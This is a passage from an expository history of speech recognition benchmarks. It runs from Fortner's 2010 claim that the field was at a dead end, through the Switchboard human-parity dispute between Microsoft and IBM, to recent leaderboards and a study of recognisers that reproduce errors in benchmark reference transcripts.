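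This left Fortner with only the Carnegie Mellon check as evidence about accuracy after 2004. The check may have been right, since none of the replies gave a lower error rate for conversation from those years. But Fortner treated the absence of test results as evidence that progress had stopped, when it was a reason for uncertainty.

Jeff Foley of Nuance, the company that sold the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, objected that Fortner had mixed up different tasks. His comment survives in a forum post by kmaclean (2010), also titled *Rest in Peas*. Foley wrote that discussing speech recognition is "useless without defining the task". Dragon transcribed one familiar speaker who talked into a close microphone and knew they were speaking to a computer. Its accuracy on this task was far better than 80%. Foley also conceded much of what Fortner cared about. He said that conversation was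 a different task, that Nuance did not claim Dragon could handle it, and that other technologies for it were still being developed.

Nuance had a commercial interest in reporting high accuracy for its Dragon software. Bahner quoted the company's claim that version 9 was 99% accurate as soon as the user installed it, whereas the 2004 version reached that level only after the user read a prepared script aloud. When a user reported similar accuracy in a comment on Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman suspected that the true error rate was somewhat higher than 1%. But he also explained that dictation could work so well because the program adapts to one person's voice and usual vocabulary. The uncertainty at each point is then about the same as in a choice among 100 to 300 equally likely words.

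Dictation could also improve while the best research systems did not, because those systems were too slow to sell. In 1998 the best system for broadcast news needed about 2,000 hours of computing for each hour of speech. Pallett and colleagues report that its WER was 13.5%, compared with 16.1% for the best system that took under ten hours per hour of speech. A dictation program has to keep up with the speaker on an ordinary computer. Huang, Baker and Reddy write in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that the makers of Dragon aimed for the best recognition that desktop computers of the day could run in real time. Each faster generation of computers let them use methods that had been too slow before.

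Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* accepted that accuracy seemed to have stagnated, but criticized Fortner for saying almost nothing about mobile phones. People were starting to search the web and dictate messages by voice on their phones, which didn't require a computer to follow a conversation between two strangers. The reply was about usefulness, which can grow while accuracy on a fixed test stays the same.

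### Kling's lesson about Kurzweil

Kling used Fortner's essay against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded a speech recognition company and predicted that machines would inevitably become intelligent. Kling argued that raw computing power isn't enough to solve complex problems, so he thought it silly to predict that people will be able to emulate a brain once a computer has as many logic gates as a brain has neurons.

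Kling's conclusion from the chart depended on four assumptions. The first was that accuracy had stayed flat while researchers were seriously trying to raise it with more computing power. Fortner said the extra power had made no difference, but he also said that the funders and many of the researchers had since given up. The second was that the plateau reflected a limit on what computing power can do, though it may have reflected only a limit of one way of using it. The third was that speech recognition resembles brain emulation closely enough for failure in one to predict failure in the other. The fourth was that Kurzweil's forecast depended on computing power alone. One of Kling's readers replied that it also depended on rapidly improving brain scans, which would supply patterns for engineers to copy.

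Kling's narrower claim, that computing power alone is insufficient, could be true even if all these objections are right. But we can't infer from it how long researchers will take to find whatever else they need. Extra computing power may do little good for years and then become very valuable when somebody finds a method that can use it.

### Pierce's verdict in 1969

In 1969, 41 years before Fortner, John Pierce made a similar judgement about speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. Liberman (2010) quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the scientist who led IBM's speech research.

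Pierce accused speech researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit. A typical one, he wrote, built an elaborate system that "either does very little or flops in an obscure way", and nobody learned anything reliable from it. He also argued that people catch only part of what others say and guess the rest from their knowledge of the language and the subject. Furui (古井, 2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that no machine could type out speech in general unless its intelligence and knowledge of the language were comparable to a native speaker's.

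Furui writes that this view led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research for several years, until a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. Liberman writes that Pierce's intervention halted most such research in the United States. That may be slightly too strong, because Huang, Baker and Reddy describe how DARPA paid several groups to work on speech understanding in the 1970s. Liberman also mentions that IBM pursued general dictation from 1972, while most others who stayed in the field worked on small problems, such as recognising single words from one speaker.

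The NTT researcher restarted work at one laboratory, but the field still had to answer Pierce's complaint that its experiments taught nobody anything. When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, he made the laboratories compete on a fixed task with shared data and automatic scoring. Liberman says that DARPA mainly wanted to convince sceptics that it would not spend money on glamour and deceit again. Some researchers complained that the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten. But the tests let funders see gradual progress before any product had become a great success. In December 2010, seven months after Fortner's essay, Liberman wrote that many small improvements over several decades had made speech recognition workable for many purposes, without any major breakthrough.

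Fortner had decades of measurements that Pierce lacked, many of them from tests that DARPA had set up to answer people like Pierce. But both men inferred from the way people recognise speech that a machine would have to understand language before it could do much better. Hofstadter had made a similar inference about chess, and engineers in both fields succeeded by other methods.

### Neural networks replace the Gaussian mixture

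The recognisers that Fortner criticised looked for the words H that were most probable given the speech signal S. By Bayes' theorem, this probability is proportional to the product of two others:

P(H | S) ∝ P(S | H) × P(H)

The language model estimates P(H), the probability that someone would say those words at all. The acoustic model estimates P(S | H), the probability that the words, if spoken, would produce that signal.

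Fortner was right that speech recognition systems relied heavily on guessing. In the experiment described on Language Log, Chin-Hui Lee and his student I-Fan Chen kept the acoustic model fixed and changed only the language model. WER was 5.1% when the language model predicted each word from the two words before it, 7.4% when it used only one preceding word, and 32.8% when it used only the general frequency of each word. Without any language model, WER was 69.2%.

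Lee drew a different conclusion from Fortner's. Language Log cites a 1978 study as a sign of how well people can recognise words without context. The study used a vocabulary of more than 26,000 words, spoken one at a time, and the error rate was only 2.3%. Extending the trend in Lee and Chen's results to a vocabulary of that size suggests that a recogniser would get about 90% of the words wrong. Language Log warned that this extrapolation is unreliable, partly because isolated words are easier to recognise than connected speech. Still, it seems that clear speech contained far more information than recognisers were extracting. Fortner had written that the sound doesn't carry enough information for reliable interpretation, so he looked to grammar and meaning for the solution. If Lee was right, a better acoustic model could achieve a lot without any understanding of language.

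Between 2009 and 2012, researchers developed such a model. A recogniser describes the sound about every 10 milliseconds with a list of numbers, x, computed from a window of about 25 milliseconds. It treats each speech sound as a series of hidden states, and for every state s it needs to know how likely that state is to produce x. Before 2010 the best recognisers typically estimated this with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves:

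p(x | s) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x)

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre and spread, and the weights w add up to 1. During training, the system adjusts the curves to fit the recorded examples of each state. A mixture with enough curves can approximate almost any pattern, but a complicated pattern may require a great many.

A deep neural network consists of several layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. The network works in the opposite direction from the mixture. It takes x as its input and estimates the probability of every state at once, p(s | x). Bayes' theorem then converts the output into the quantity that the rest of the recogniser needs:

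p(x | s) ∝ p(s | x) / p(s)

Here p(s) is the frequency of the state in the training data. Because of this conversion, researchers could replace the Gaussian mixture with a network and leave the other components alone. Huang, Baker and Reddy regard this as the great advantage of the combined system, since it could use decades of earlier work directly. They credit researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft with pioneering the approach.

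Frank Seide and colleagues reported the first large reductions in error in 2011, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported more in 2012. Wizwand's *Speech Recognition on Hub5'00 Full (test)* lists published results on a set of telephone conversations. In its figures from 2014, a system with a Gaussian mixture has a word error rate of 25.8% and one with a neural network has 18.4%, a reduction of more than a quarter.

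The same list suggests that Fortner was too quick to dismiss extra data. Deep Speech, a recogniser from 2014 that gave a neural network an even larger role, had a WER of 25.9% when its developers trained it only on Switchboard calls, no better than the Gaussian mixture. When they added Fisher, a second collection of telephone calls, its WER fell to 16%.

### What Fortner got right

Fortner was right that the existing method was old, relied heavily on guessing and was far from human accuracy on conversation, and that a large further improvement would need a new idea. Many speech researchers were also pessimistic at the time, with some reason. Neural networks were not an obvious answer in 2010, because Baker and colleagues had already listed them among the field's existing techniques and they had not yet transformed the field.

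But he mistook the limits of one component for the limits of the whole statistical approach. The new recognisers still learned from data and chose the most probable words. Huang, Baker and Reddy report that most of them kept the old kind of language model, which counts short sequences of words. The researchers had replaced the part that handled the sound without needing a theory of grammar or meaning.

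The funding didn't disappear for long either. In 2011 Harper presented Babel, a new programme run by the research agency of the US intelligence services. Existing recognisers worked best on fairly clean English, and engineers needed months or years to build one for another language. With Babel, the sponsors again chose a harder task, aiming to cut this time to a week while using recordings from places such as streets and moving cars.

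Fortner may well have been right that Gaussian mixtures were unlikely to reach human accuracy on conversation. But he also said that the field was at a dead end, and a flat error rate could not show that. The error rate would have been just as flat whether the next good idea was two years away or fifty. By 2017, companies were claiming human parity on Switchboard, the same collection of calls on which he had said progress was over.

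## Telephone conversations and the claim of human parity

The parity claims of 2016 and 2017 rest on 40 telephone calls that NIST used to test speech recognisers in March 2000. Microsoft reported that its recogniser transcribed these calls as accurately as professional transcribers. IBM then commissioned its own transcripts and found that careful transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft had measured, so the two companies disagreed more about how many errors people make than about the machines.

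### The test calls

Half of the calls are from Switchboard and half from CallHome. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002), an automated operator connected Switchboard's recruits, who were strangers, and announced a topic for them to discuss. The Switchboard half of the test has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words in 2.1 hours. The CallHome half has about as many words, but its speakers talk to friends and family about whatever they like.

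NIST took its 20 calls from a much larger collection, also called Switchboard. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) describes the collection as about 2,430 calls by more than 500 speakers, 48 of whom took part at least 20 times. Repeated speakers were useful for research on identifying people by voice, but they also meant that a new call could easily have a speaker from earlier calls.

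*Deep Speech* (2014) calls Switchboard the "easy" subset of the test and CallHome the "hard" one. CallHome is harder because friends speak more casually than strangers and leave more unsaid, and sometimes a second person joins in on the same line. Recognisers were also trained on few such calls. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) describes a recogniser trained on 1,975 hours of telephone speech, only 15 of them from CallHome.

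### The scores from 1995 to 2021

Cambridge University's recogniser had the lowest word error rate (WER) of any single system in the original test. Hain, Woodland and colleagues, in *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, report a WER of 25.4% over all 40 calls. The other single systems in NIST's published results (2000) had WERs from 29.0% to 49.1%.

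Researchers kept using the same calls for two decades. In the table below, the figures for 1995 and 2015 come from IBM's 2015 paper. The later figures come from Xiong, Droppo and colleagues' *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Saon, Kurata and colleagues' *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), a 2017 Microsoft announcement, and Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury's *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021).

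| Year | Laboratory | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% (earlier test set) | – |
| 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3% | 31.4% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | – |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% |

The drop from 43% to 19.3% probably exaggerates the progress of the late 1990s, because the calls changed as well as the recognisers. Cambridge's 1998 system, for example, had a WER of 39.5% on that year's test, and its 2000 system had 25.4% on the 2000 test, an apparent gain of 14.1 points. But when Hain and colleagues ran the 2000 system on the 1998 calls, its WER was 35.0%. Only 4.5 points of the gain came from a better recogniser, and the rest from easier calls. Hain and colleagues suggest that the new Switchboard calls had clearer sound and fewer hesitations and false starts.

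From 2000 onwards the calls stayed the same, and the error rate on Switchboard fell by more than three quarters.

Microsoft's 2016 system combined several recognisers. Their acoustic models were neural networks, most of them trained on about 2,000 hours of calls. Each network worked with a simple language model to produce up to 500 candidate transcripts for each stretch of speech. More powerful language models, some predicting words forwards and some backwards, then re-ranked the candidates. For one network, this step cut the WER on Switchboard from 8.6% to 6.6%, so predicting words from context still helped a great deal. Finally, the system lined up the candidates from the different networks and chose the most probable word at each position. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports that the individual recognisers had error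 rates of 6.4% to 7.7%, and none of them matched people on its own.

### Where the 4% figure came from

Before 2016, researchers usually gave the human error rate on Switchboard as 4%. IBM's 2015 paper used this figure when it predicted that machines would reach human accuracy within the next decade. The figure came from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), a review of studies that compared the two. For telephone conversation, Lippmann compared the 4% with a machine error rate of 43%.

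Court reporters and temporary employees typed the original Switchboard transcripts. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words of the transcripts. They listened repeatedly to both sides of each call, looked at plots of the sound wave, and voted on passages that were faint, fast or drowned out by the other speaker. They found an average error rate of 4%.

This was a reasonable way to measure human error, and 14,000 words is a fair sample. But Lippmann's only reference for the result is "A. Martin, 1996. Personal communication", so readers could not find out how Martin chose the passages or counted the errors. The words also came from different calls than those in the 2000 test. According to OpenSLR, a site that distributes speech data, the first transcripts of the Switchboard collection had error rates above 10%. If these were the same transcripts, either Martin's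 sample was unusually clean or the two counts followed different rules.

### Microsoft's 5.9% and IBM's 5.1%

Xiong and colleagues measured human error on the test calls. Microsoft was already sending recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, and one week the researchers added the test calls to the batch without comment. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected the errors. Like the machine, the transcribers received short pieces of one speaker's side of the call, without the other speaker's replies. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

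In the revised report of February 2017, the machine scored 5.8% and 11.0%. The difference on Switchboard was about 20 words out of 21,400. Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically significant difference between people and machine, so it was fair to call the result "parity" but not "better than people".

The transcribers had no special instructions and didn't know the scoring rules. The rules allow a transcript to omit hesitations such as "uh", so Microsoft deleted them all from the machine's output before scoring it. On Switchboard, the transcribers' most common substitution error was writing "hmm" for a hesitation. But the researchers also tidied the human transcripts to fit the reference, partly by trial and error. Stolcke and Droppo admit that this was "cheating" in favour of the transcribers.

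IBM's researchers thought 5.9% seemed high and arranged a more careful test with the transcription company Appen. Appen chose transcribers who had done good work before and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three people transcribed all the calls independently, spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech and listening to it three or four times. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked their work. Saon and colleagues report these error rates:

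| | Switchboard, before and after checking | CallHome, before and after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2 | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |

IBM took the best transcriber's checked results, 5.1% and 6.8%, as the human error rate. This slightly favours people, since IBM chose that transcriber by looking at the test scores. But it hardly affects the verdict, because the checked transcripts average 5.3% and 7.4%, and the error rates of Microsoft's machine are higher than those too.

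Microsoft's and IBM's human error rates differ by less than a percentage point on Switchboard and by 4.5 points on CallHome. Most of the CallHome gap is due to Microsoft's transcribers leaving out more words. They omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. IBM's researchers told Stolcke and Droppo that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking.

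Microsoft's researchers found that error rates for both people and machines nearly doubled from Switchboard to the more casual speech of CallHome, and inferred that the same speech is difficult for both. IBM's results weaken that inference. When people had time and context, the best transcriber's error rate rose by only a third, while the machine's still nearly doubled.

### Which baseline to use

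Whether a word error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard counts as human parity depends on which estimate of human error it is compared with. It is lower than Microsoft's estimate of 5.9%, but higher than IBM's 5.1% and Lippmann's 4%.

Microsoft's baseline suits a company deciding whether to replace its transcription supplier, because it measures what such a supplier ordinarily delivers. IBM's baseline is better for judging whether a machine can recognise conversation as well as a person can, because mistakes made through haste or boredom don't reflect the limits of human hearing. In a Linguistic Data Consortium comparison on another set of calls, transcribers differed from one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly.

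Even IBM's 5.1% is not the best that people could do. Stolcke and Droppo point out that one could hire more transcribers or let them discuss their disagreements. Lippmann describes a test on sentences from business news in which individual listeners had an error rate of 1.9%, while a majority vote among three of them had 0.5%. Microsoft's machine also combined the outputs of several models, so a group of people would arguably have been a fair comparison. Nobody has shown how much extra human effort the comparison should allow, so there is no single human error rate for a machine to reach.

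IBM raised the standard within months of a competitor's success, but its researchers also applied the new standard to their own system and said that at 5.5% it had not reached parity either. The timing looks like moving the goalposts, yet they had expected to confirm the 4% figure and instead published one that was easier for machines to match. Microsoft had also just replaced the 4% with an easier target. Both companies explained how they got their figures, so outsiders could judge which one suited their purpose. Microsoft accepted IBM's result and announced later in 2017 that its improved system had reached 5.1%.

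### Familiar voices and tuned settings

IBM's researchers also objected to the test. Thirty-six of the 40 Switchboard speakers appear in other calls that the laboratories used for training, some in as many as eight. Neural networks are good at memorising speech patterns, so a system may do better with a voice from its training data. Stolcke and Droppo suppose that the overlap was an oversight when NIST selected the calls.

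They also checked whether familiarity with a speaker's voice helped the machine. Its average error rate was 5.9% for the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones, because the new speakers were harder to understand. Microsoft's human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, showed a similar gap, with error rates of 6.0% and 7.7%.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but four speakers are too few to rule out a small one. In 2016 the machine's lead over people was a tenth of a percentage point, so even a small benefit from familiar voices could have decided which came out ahead.

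The type of call may matter more than the individual voices. Nearly all the training data consisted of calls between strangers discussing a set topic, like the Switchboard test calls. IBM's researchers argued that this mismatch with CallHome was one reason their machine did so much worse on it. They considered human parity attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" for CallHome.

Researchers can also fit a system to a test without training on it, by trying many settings and keeping those that score best. Microsoft avoided this in 2016 by choosing its settings on a separate set of calls from 2002. In 2021, Tüske and colleagues optimised some settings on the 2000 test itself. They acknowledge this as one possible reason why their error rate of 4.3% was below the human rate of 5.1%, along with the familiar speakers and the possibility that 5.1% overstates human error. They also ran the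 system on other sets of calls to check their results.

### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

Two transcripts can have the same number of errors and still differ in quality. Stolcke and Droppo compared the human and machine transcripts from Microsoft's experiment and found them surprisingly similar. Speakers who were hard for the machine were usually hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both people and the machine most often made errors on short words such as "I", "it" and "and".

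There was one clear difference between the machine's errors and the transcribers'. People say "uh" to keep their turn while they think, and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on. On Switchboard, the machine mistook a hesitation for an acknowledgement 29 times, and the transcribers did so four times. This may be because people follow whose turn it is to speak. Or, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, hurried transcribers may have mixed up the two sounds in the training data. Either way, the confusion adds only about 0.2 points to the error rate.

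Stolcke and Droppo also tried an informal version of the Turing test on visitors to a speech technology conference in New Orleans. Visitors saw the correct text of a passage beside the human and machine transcripts, with the errors highlighted, and had to pick the human one. The visitors, most of whom had some background in speech processing, chose correctly in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly different from guessing.

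With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 58%. The visitors also had no sound, because the playback did not work. They judged one passage at a time and might have missed a pattern that appears only when somebody counts thousands of errors.

Mansfield, Ng and colleagues did such a count in 2021, in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, using the same transcripts. They could not reproduce the earlier error rates because the Microsoft researchers had not described in detail how they tidied the text. Under Mansfield and Ng's own tidying rules, the machine's error rate was 6.9% on Switchboard and 12.9% on CallHome, compared with 7.0% and 14.0% for people. The machine and human rates were still roughly equal, but the change in rules had moved all four by a percentage point or more.

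They then sorted the errors by type. On CallHome, the machine omitted 49% fewer words than the transcribers did, but it was 80% more likely to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or a main verb, and about three times as likely to insert one that nobody had said.

The transcribers were especially likely to leave out small conversational words such as "uh", "uh-huh" and "well". They missed 8% of these on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome. Mansfield and colleagues suggest that some transcribers may save effort by skipping unclear words. The machine's developers, by contrast, had tuned it to balance omissions against insertions, because that gives the lowest WER.

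The human transcript is probably better for a reader who wants to know what a caller said, since a missing "uh-huh" does little harm and a wrong noun can mislead. A computer that takes part in conversation also needs words like "uh-huh", because speakers use them to manage whose turn it is to speak. Mansfield and colleagues conclude that such a computer may have to transcribe better than people do, since listeners respond to these words even when they would fail to write them down.

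### Correcting the answer key

The reference transcripts also contain errors. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a professional linguist check the Switchboard references against the recordings. Most of the changes involved contractions. A program that prepared the original references had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am", so a single mistake often counted twice.

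IBM gave Faria and colleagues the output of its 2021 system, which had an error rate of 4.39% when scored with the old references and an updated list of equivalent spellings. The corrected references reduced this to 2.72%. That drop of 1.7 points is about twice the gap between the human error rates on Switchboard that Microsoft and IBM had argued over. Further changes to the scoring rules, such as ignoring hesitations and acknowledgements, lowered the error rate to 2.30%.

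The 2.3% isn't comparable with the human 5.1%, because nobody has scored IBM's careful transcribers against the corrected references, which would very probably lower their error rate too. Faria and colleagues did score new transcripts from commercial services, and the table below gives some of the results. Precision is the share of a transcript's words that are correct, so it ignores omissions.

| Transcript | WER | Precision | Price per minute |
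|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 2021 research system | 2.30% | 98.1% | – |
| TranscribeMe, human, "verbatim" quality | 4.33% | 97.5% | $2.75 |
| Microsoft's commercial recogniser | 4.50% | 96.4% | $0.03 |
| Rev, human | 4.84% | 97.3% | $1.25 |
| Google's commercial recogniser | 6.42% | 95.3% | $0.07 |
| TranscribeMe, human, "first draft" quality | 12.95% | 97.3% | $0.79 |

IBM's research system beat every human service on both measures. The linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but not the machines', which if anything should have favoured the human services. But the research system had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into separate utterances. Giving Google's recogniser the same segmentation reduced its WER from 6.42% to 5.09%.

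The commercial recognisers are closer to what customers could buy, and how they compare with human transcription services depends on the measure. Microsoft's had a lower WER than one of the better human services. But all four human services in the study had higher precision than any commercial recogniser. Even the two human services with WERs above 11% did, because they left out a great deal but nearly always got right what they did write.

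### What the parity claim established

Microsoft showed in 2016 that a research system could transcribe these 40 calls about as accurately as a commercial transcription process. IBM measured more careful transcribers, so its result doesn't contradict this. Mansfield and colleagues used different rules and also found the two about equally accurate. In 2010, Fortner had called research on this kind of speech a dead end.

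The evidence that machines have caught up with careful transcribers is weaker. By 2021 IBM's system had beaten the best transcriber on Switchboard and matched the best on CallHome, with an error rate of 6.8%. Tüske and colleagues also compared it with people on three other sets of telephone calls, which they had not used to tune it. Its error rate was 6.3% on a set from 2002, against 6.0% for people, and 5.2% on one from 2004, against 4.7%. On the two parts of the 2003 set its error rates were 7.2% and 5.9%, against 4.5% for people on the whole set. These gaps are small by the standards of 1995, but people made fewer errors on all three sets.

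Microsoft's publicity made the result sound broader than it was. The title of the 2016 report claims human parity "in conversational speech recognition" without naming a test. The 2017 announcement names Switchboard, but it describes the earlier milestone as recognising the words "in a conversation" as well as professional transcribers. It gives no score for CallHome, where people talk as they do at home and where IBM's best transcriber was still much more accurate than IBM's machine. Its last paragraphs list noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

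## The harder tests that followed the parity claim

In October 2017, two months after Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached IBM's human error rate on Switchboard, Awni Hannun published a list of what recognisers still did badly. Hannun (2017), who had helped to build Baidu's recogniser Deep Speech, called the recent progress astounding in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* but thought the claims of human-level performance were too broad. He compared them to approving a self-driving car after one sunny day on the empty streets of a single town. Because his list has a date, we can use it to check whether later critics invented their demands after machines had met the earlier ones.

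### What the list contained

Hannun began with accents and background noise. The training data for recognisers came mostly from Americans speaking in quiet surroundings. In a moving car the signal-to-noise ratio can be as low as −5 decibels, meaning the noise has about three times the power of the speech. People can still understand one another at that level, but recognisers' performance worsened much faster than people's as the noise increased.

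People also talk at the same time. Switchboard has each caller on their own recording, so a recogniser tested on it never has to separate two voices. Hannun also wanted recognisers to handle new domains and changes that listeners barely notice, such as echo, a different microphone, compressed audio or an older or younger speaker.

He also made the familiar objection that word error rate (WER) ignores meaning. Dropping "up" from "let's meet up Tuesday" is harmless, but replacing "Tuesday" with "today" changes the meaning. A WER of 5% is one error per 20 words, about the length of an English sentence, so in the worst case every sentence contains an error.

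His last complaint was about speed. Products often needed a transcript within tens of milliseconds of the speaker finishing. The best networks of 2017 processed each utterance forwards and backwards, so they couldn't start properly until the speaker had stopped. Laboratories also combined several recognisers, which required two to eight times as much computation for a small gain in accuracy.

Speed was the only item on Hannun's list for which he set anything close to a threshold for success. He didn't say, for example, what error rate in a noisy car would be low enough, so people can disagree about whether a system has met the other items.

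Microsoft had already acknowledged several of these gaps in its August announcement, including noise and accents. Beaver adds that Microsoft's speech group openly told audiences that parity on one benchmark did not mean parity in every situation. The company and its critic therefore disagreed much more about how to word the claim than about what work remained.

### Learning from speech that nobody had carefully transcribed

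Hannun doubted that more training data would be enough to handle accents. A good recogniser for American English alone needed more than 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, and nobody could afford to transcribe that much for every dialect. Researchers then found two ways to use speech without careful transcripts.

In the first, a network learns from audio alone. The training program hides short stretches of a recording, and the network has to pick the sound that belongs in each gap from several candidates. This teaches it which sounds tend to go together, so it then needs only a little transcribed speech to connect them with letters. In 2020, researchers at Facebook reported that their system wav2vec 2.0, after training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, needed ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a WER of 4.8% on clean audiobook recordings.

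The second way is to accept imperfect transcripts. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's recogniser Whisper. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, about 340 times as much speech as Microsoft had used in 2016. Many of the transcripts contained mistakes, but the recordings covered a wide range of voices, microphones, subjects and languages.

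The design of recognisers changed as well. The older ones had separate acoustic and language models. In Whisper, an encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, using both those numbers and the words it has already written. Many newer recognisers use a large language model as the decoder, so the decoder has learned from an enormous amount of text before it processes any speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten most accurate recognisers for English as of March 2026. Of the eight with published designs, six use a large language model this way. The most accurate recogniser doesn't, so a large language model appears to help but isn't essential.

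This kind of progress can be invisible on LibriSpeech, a popular benchmark of audiobooks read by volunteers. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech's training set. Both had a WER of 2.7% on the clean part of the test. On other collections, including meetings, telephone calls and parliamentary speeches, Whisper made about 55% fewer errors on average.

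The older system had been trained on the same type of recording as the test, so its score mainly reflected how well it handled audiobooks. Whisper's LibriSpeech score was a better guide to its performance on other recordings because it had no such training. Someone who looked only at LibriSpeech scores would have wrongly concluded that training Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio had brought no improvement.

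LibriSpeech is now also close to saturation. In a table by CodeSOTA, a website that compares AI systems, the two best recognisers have WERs of 1.25% and 1.27% on the clean recordings, a difference of one word in 5,000.

### Scores across many kinds of speech

The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, is a broader test (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition). It averages WER over eight English test sets, two of them from LibriSpeech. The others contain meetings, company earnings calls, other financial meetings, TED talks, speeches in the European Parliament, and a mixture of podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos. A separate ranking covers recordings longer than 30 seconds. Srivastav and colleagues give these figures for 27 March 2026, where speed is the number of hours of short recordings that the system transcribes in one hour:

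| Recogniser | WER, short recordings | WER, long recordings | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 525 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% | 418 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% | – |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% | – |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% | 3,330 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 146 |

The ranking changes with the length of the recording. Canary Qwen is well ahead of Whisper on short recordings and level with it on long ones. Scores also differ widely between kinds of speech, which the averages don't show. Cohere's range from 1.25% on clean audiobooks to 10.86% on earnings calls.

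The best average had fallen to 5.33% by 22 May, according to CodeSOTA. By July the ranking no longer included the TED talks, which are among the easier recordings. A newer model, ARK-ASR-3B, averaged 5.04% on the remaining seven sets. Cohere's average on those sets would have been 5.84%, so the improvement was bigger than the difference between the two headline figures.

Another ranking, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives much lower error rates. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* lists Scribe v2 first with 2.3%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro second with 2.9%, and Whisper Large v3 with 4.2%. Google had not trained Gemini 3 Pro specifically for transcription. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company StepFun took first place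 in September with 1.7%. StepFun's previous model had 4.7%.

Whisper Large v3 scores 4.2% on one ranking and 7.44% on the other because the recordings differ and Artificial Analysis corrected some of the reference transcripts.

Products can also do worse than research systems on the same test. *WER We Are and WER We Think We Are* (Szymański et al., 2020) tested three commercial recognisers on the telephone calls that Microsoft and IBM had used, and on a private collection of real conversations. The error rates were significantly higher than the best published ones. This difference between laboratory systems and products, rather than the choice of benchmark, probably explains part of the gap that users noticed after 2017.

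### Recognisers that reproduce the benchmark's mistakes

Another weakness of public test sets is that developers can fit a model to them. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a voice software company, looked for signs of this in 11 open speech recognisers.

Lebryk and colleagues' main test used mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, the collection of European Parliament speeches. Where a reference transcript is wrong, a recogniser that follows the sound will differ from it. To find the mistakes, they ran four recognisers and marked every place where all four gave the same words but the reference differed. They found 1,113 suspected errors, about 3% of all the words. Human checkers had already corrected part of the collection, and their corrections included 93% of the suspected errors in that part.

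*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, shows that the six recognisers with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, from 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes in the reference transcripts. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. In one clip the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you", and so did the six models. When the researchers cloned another parliamentary speaker's voice from a recording made after the models were trained, and had it say the same sentence, five of the six wrote "Thank you".

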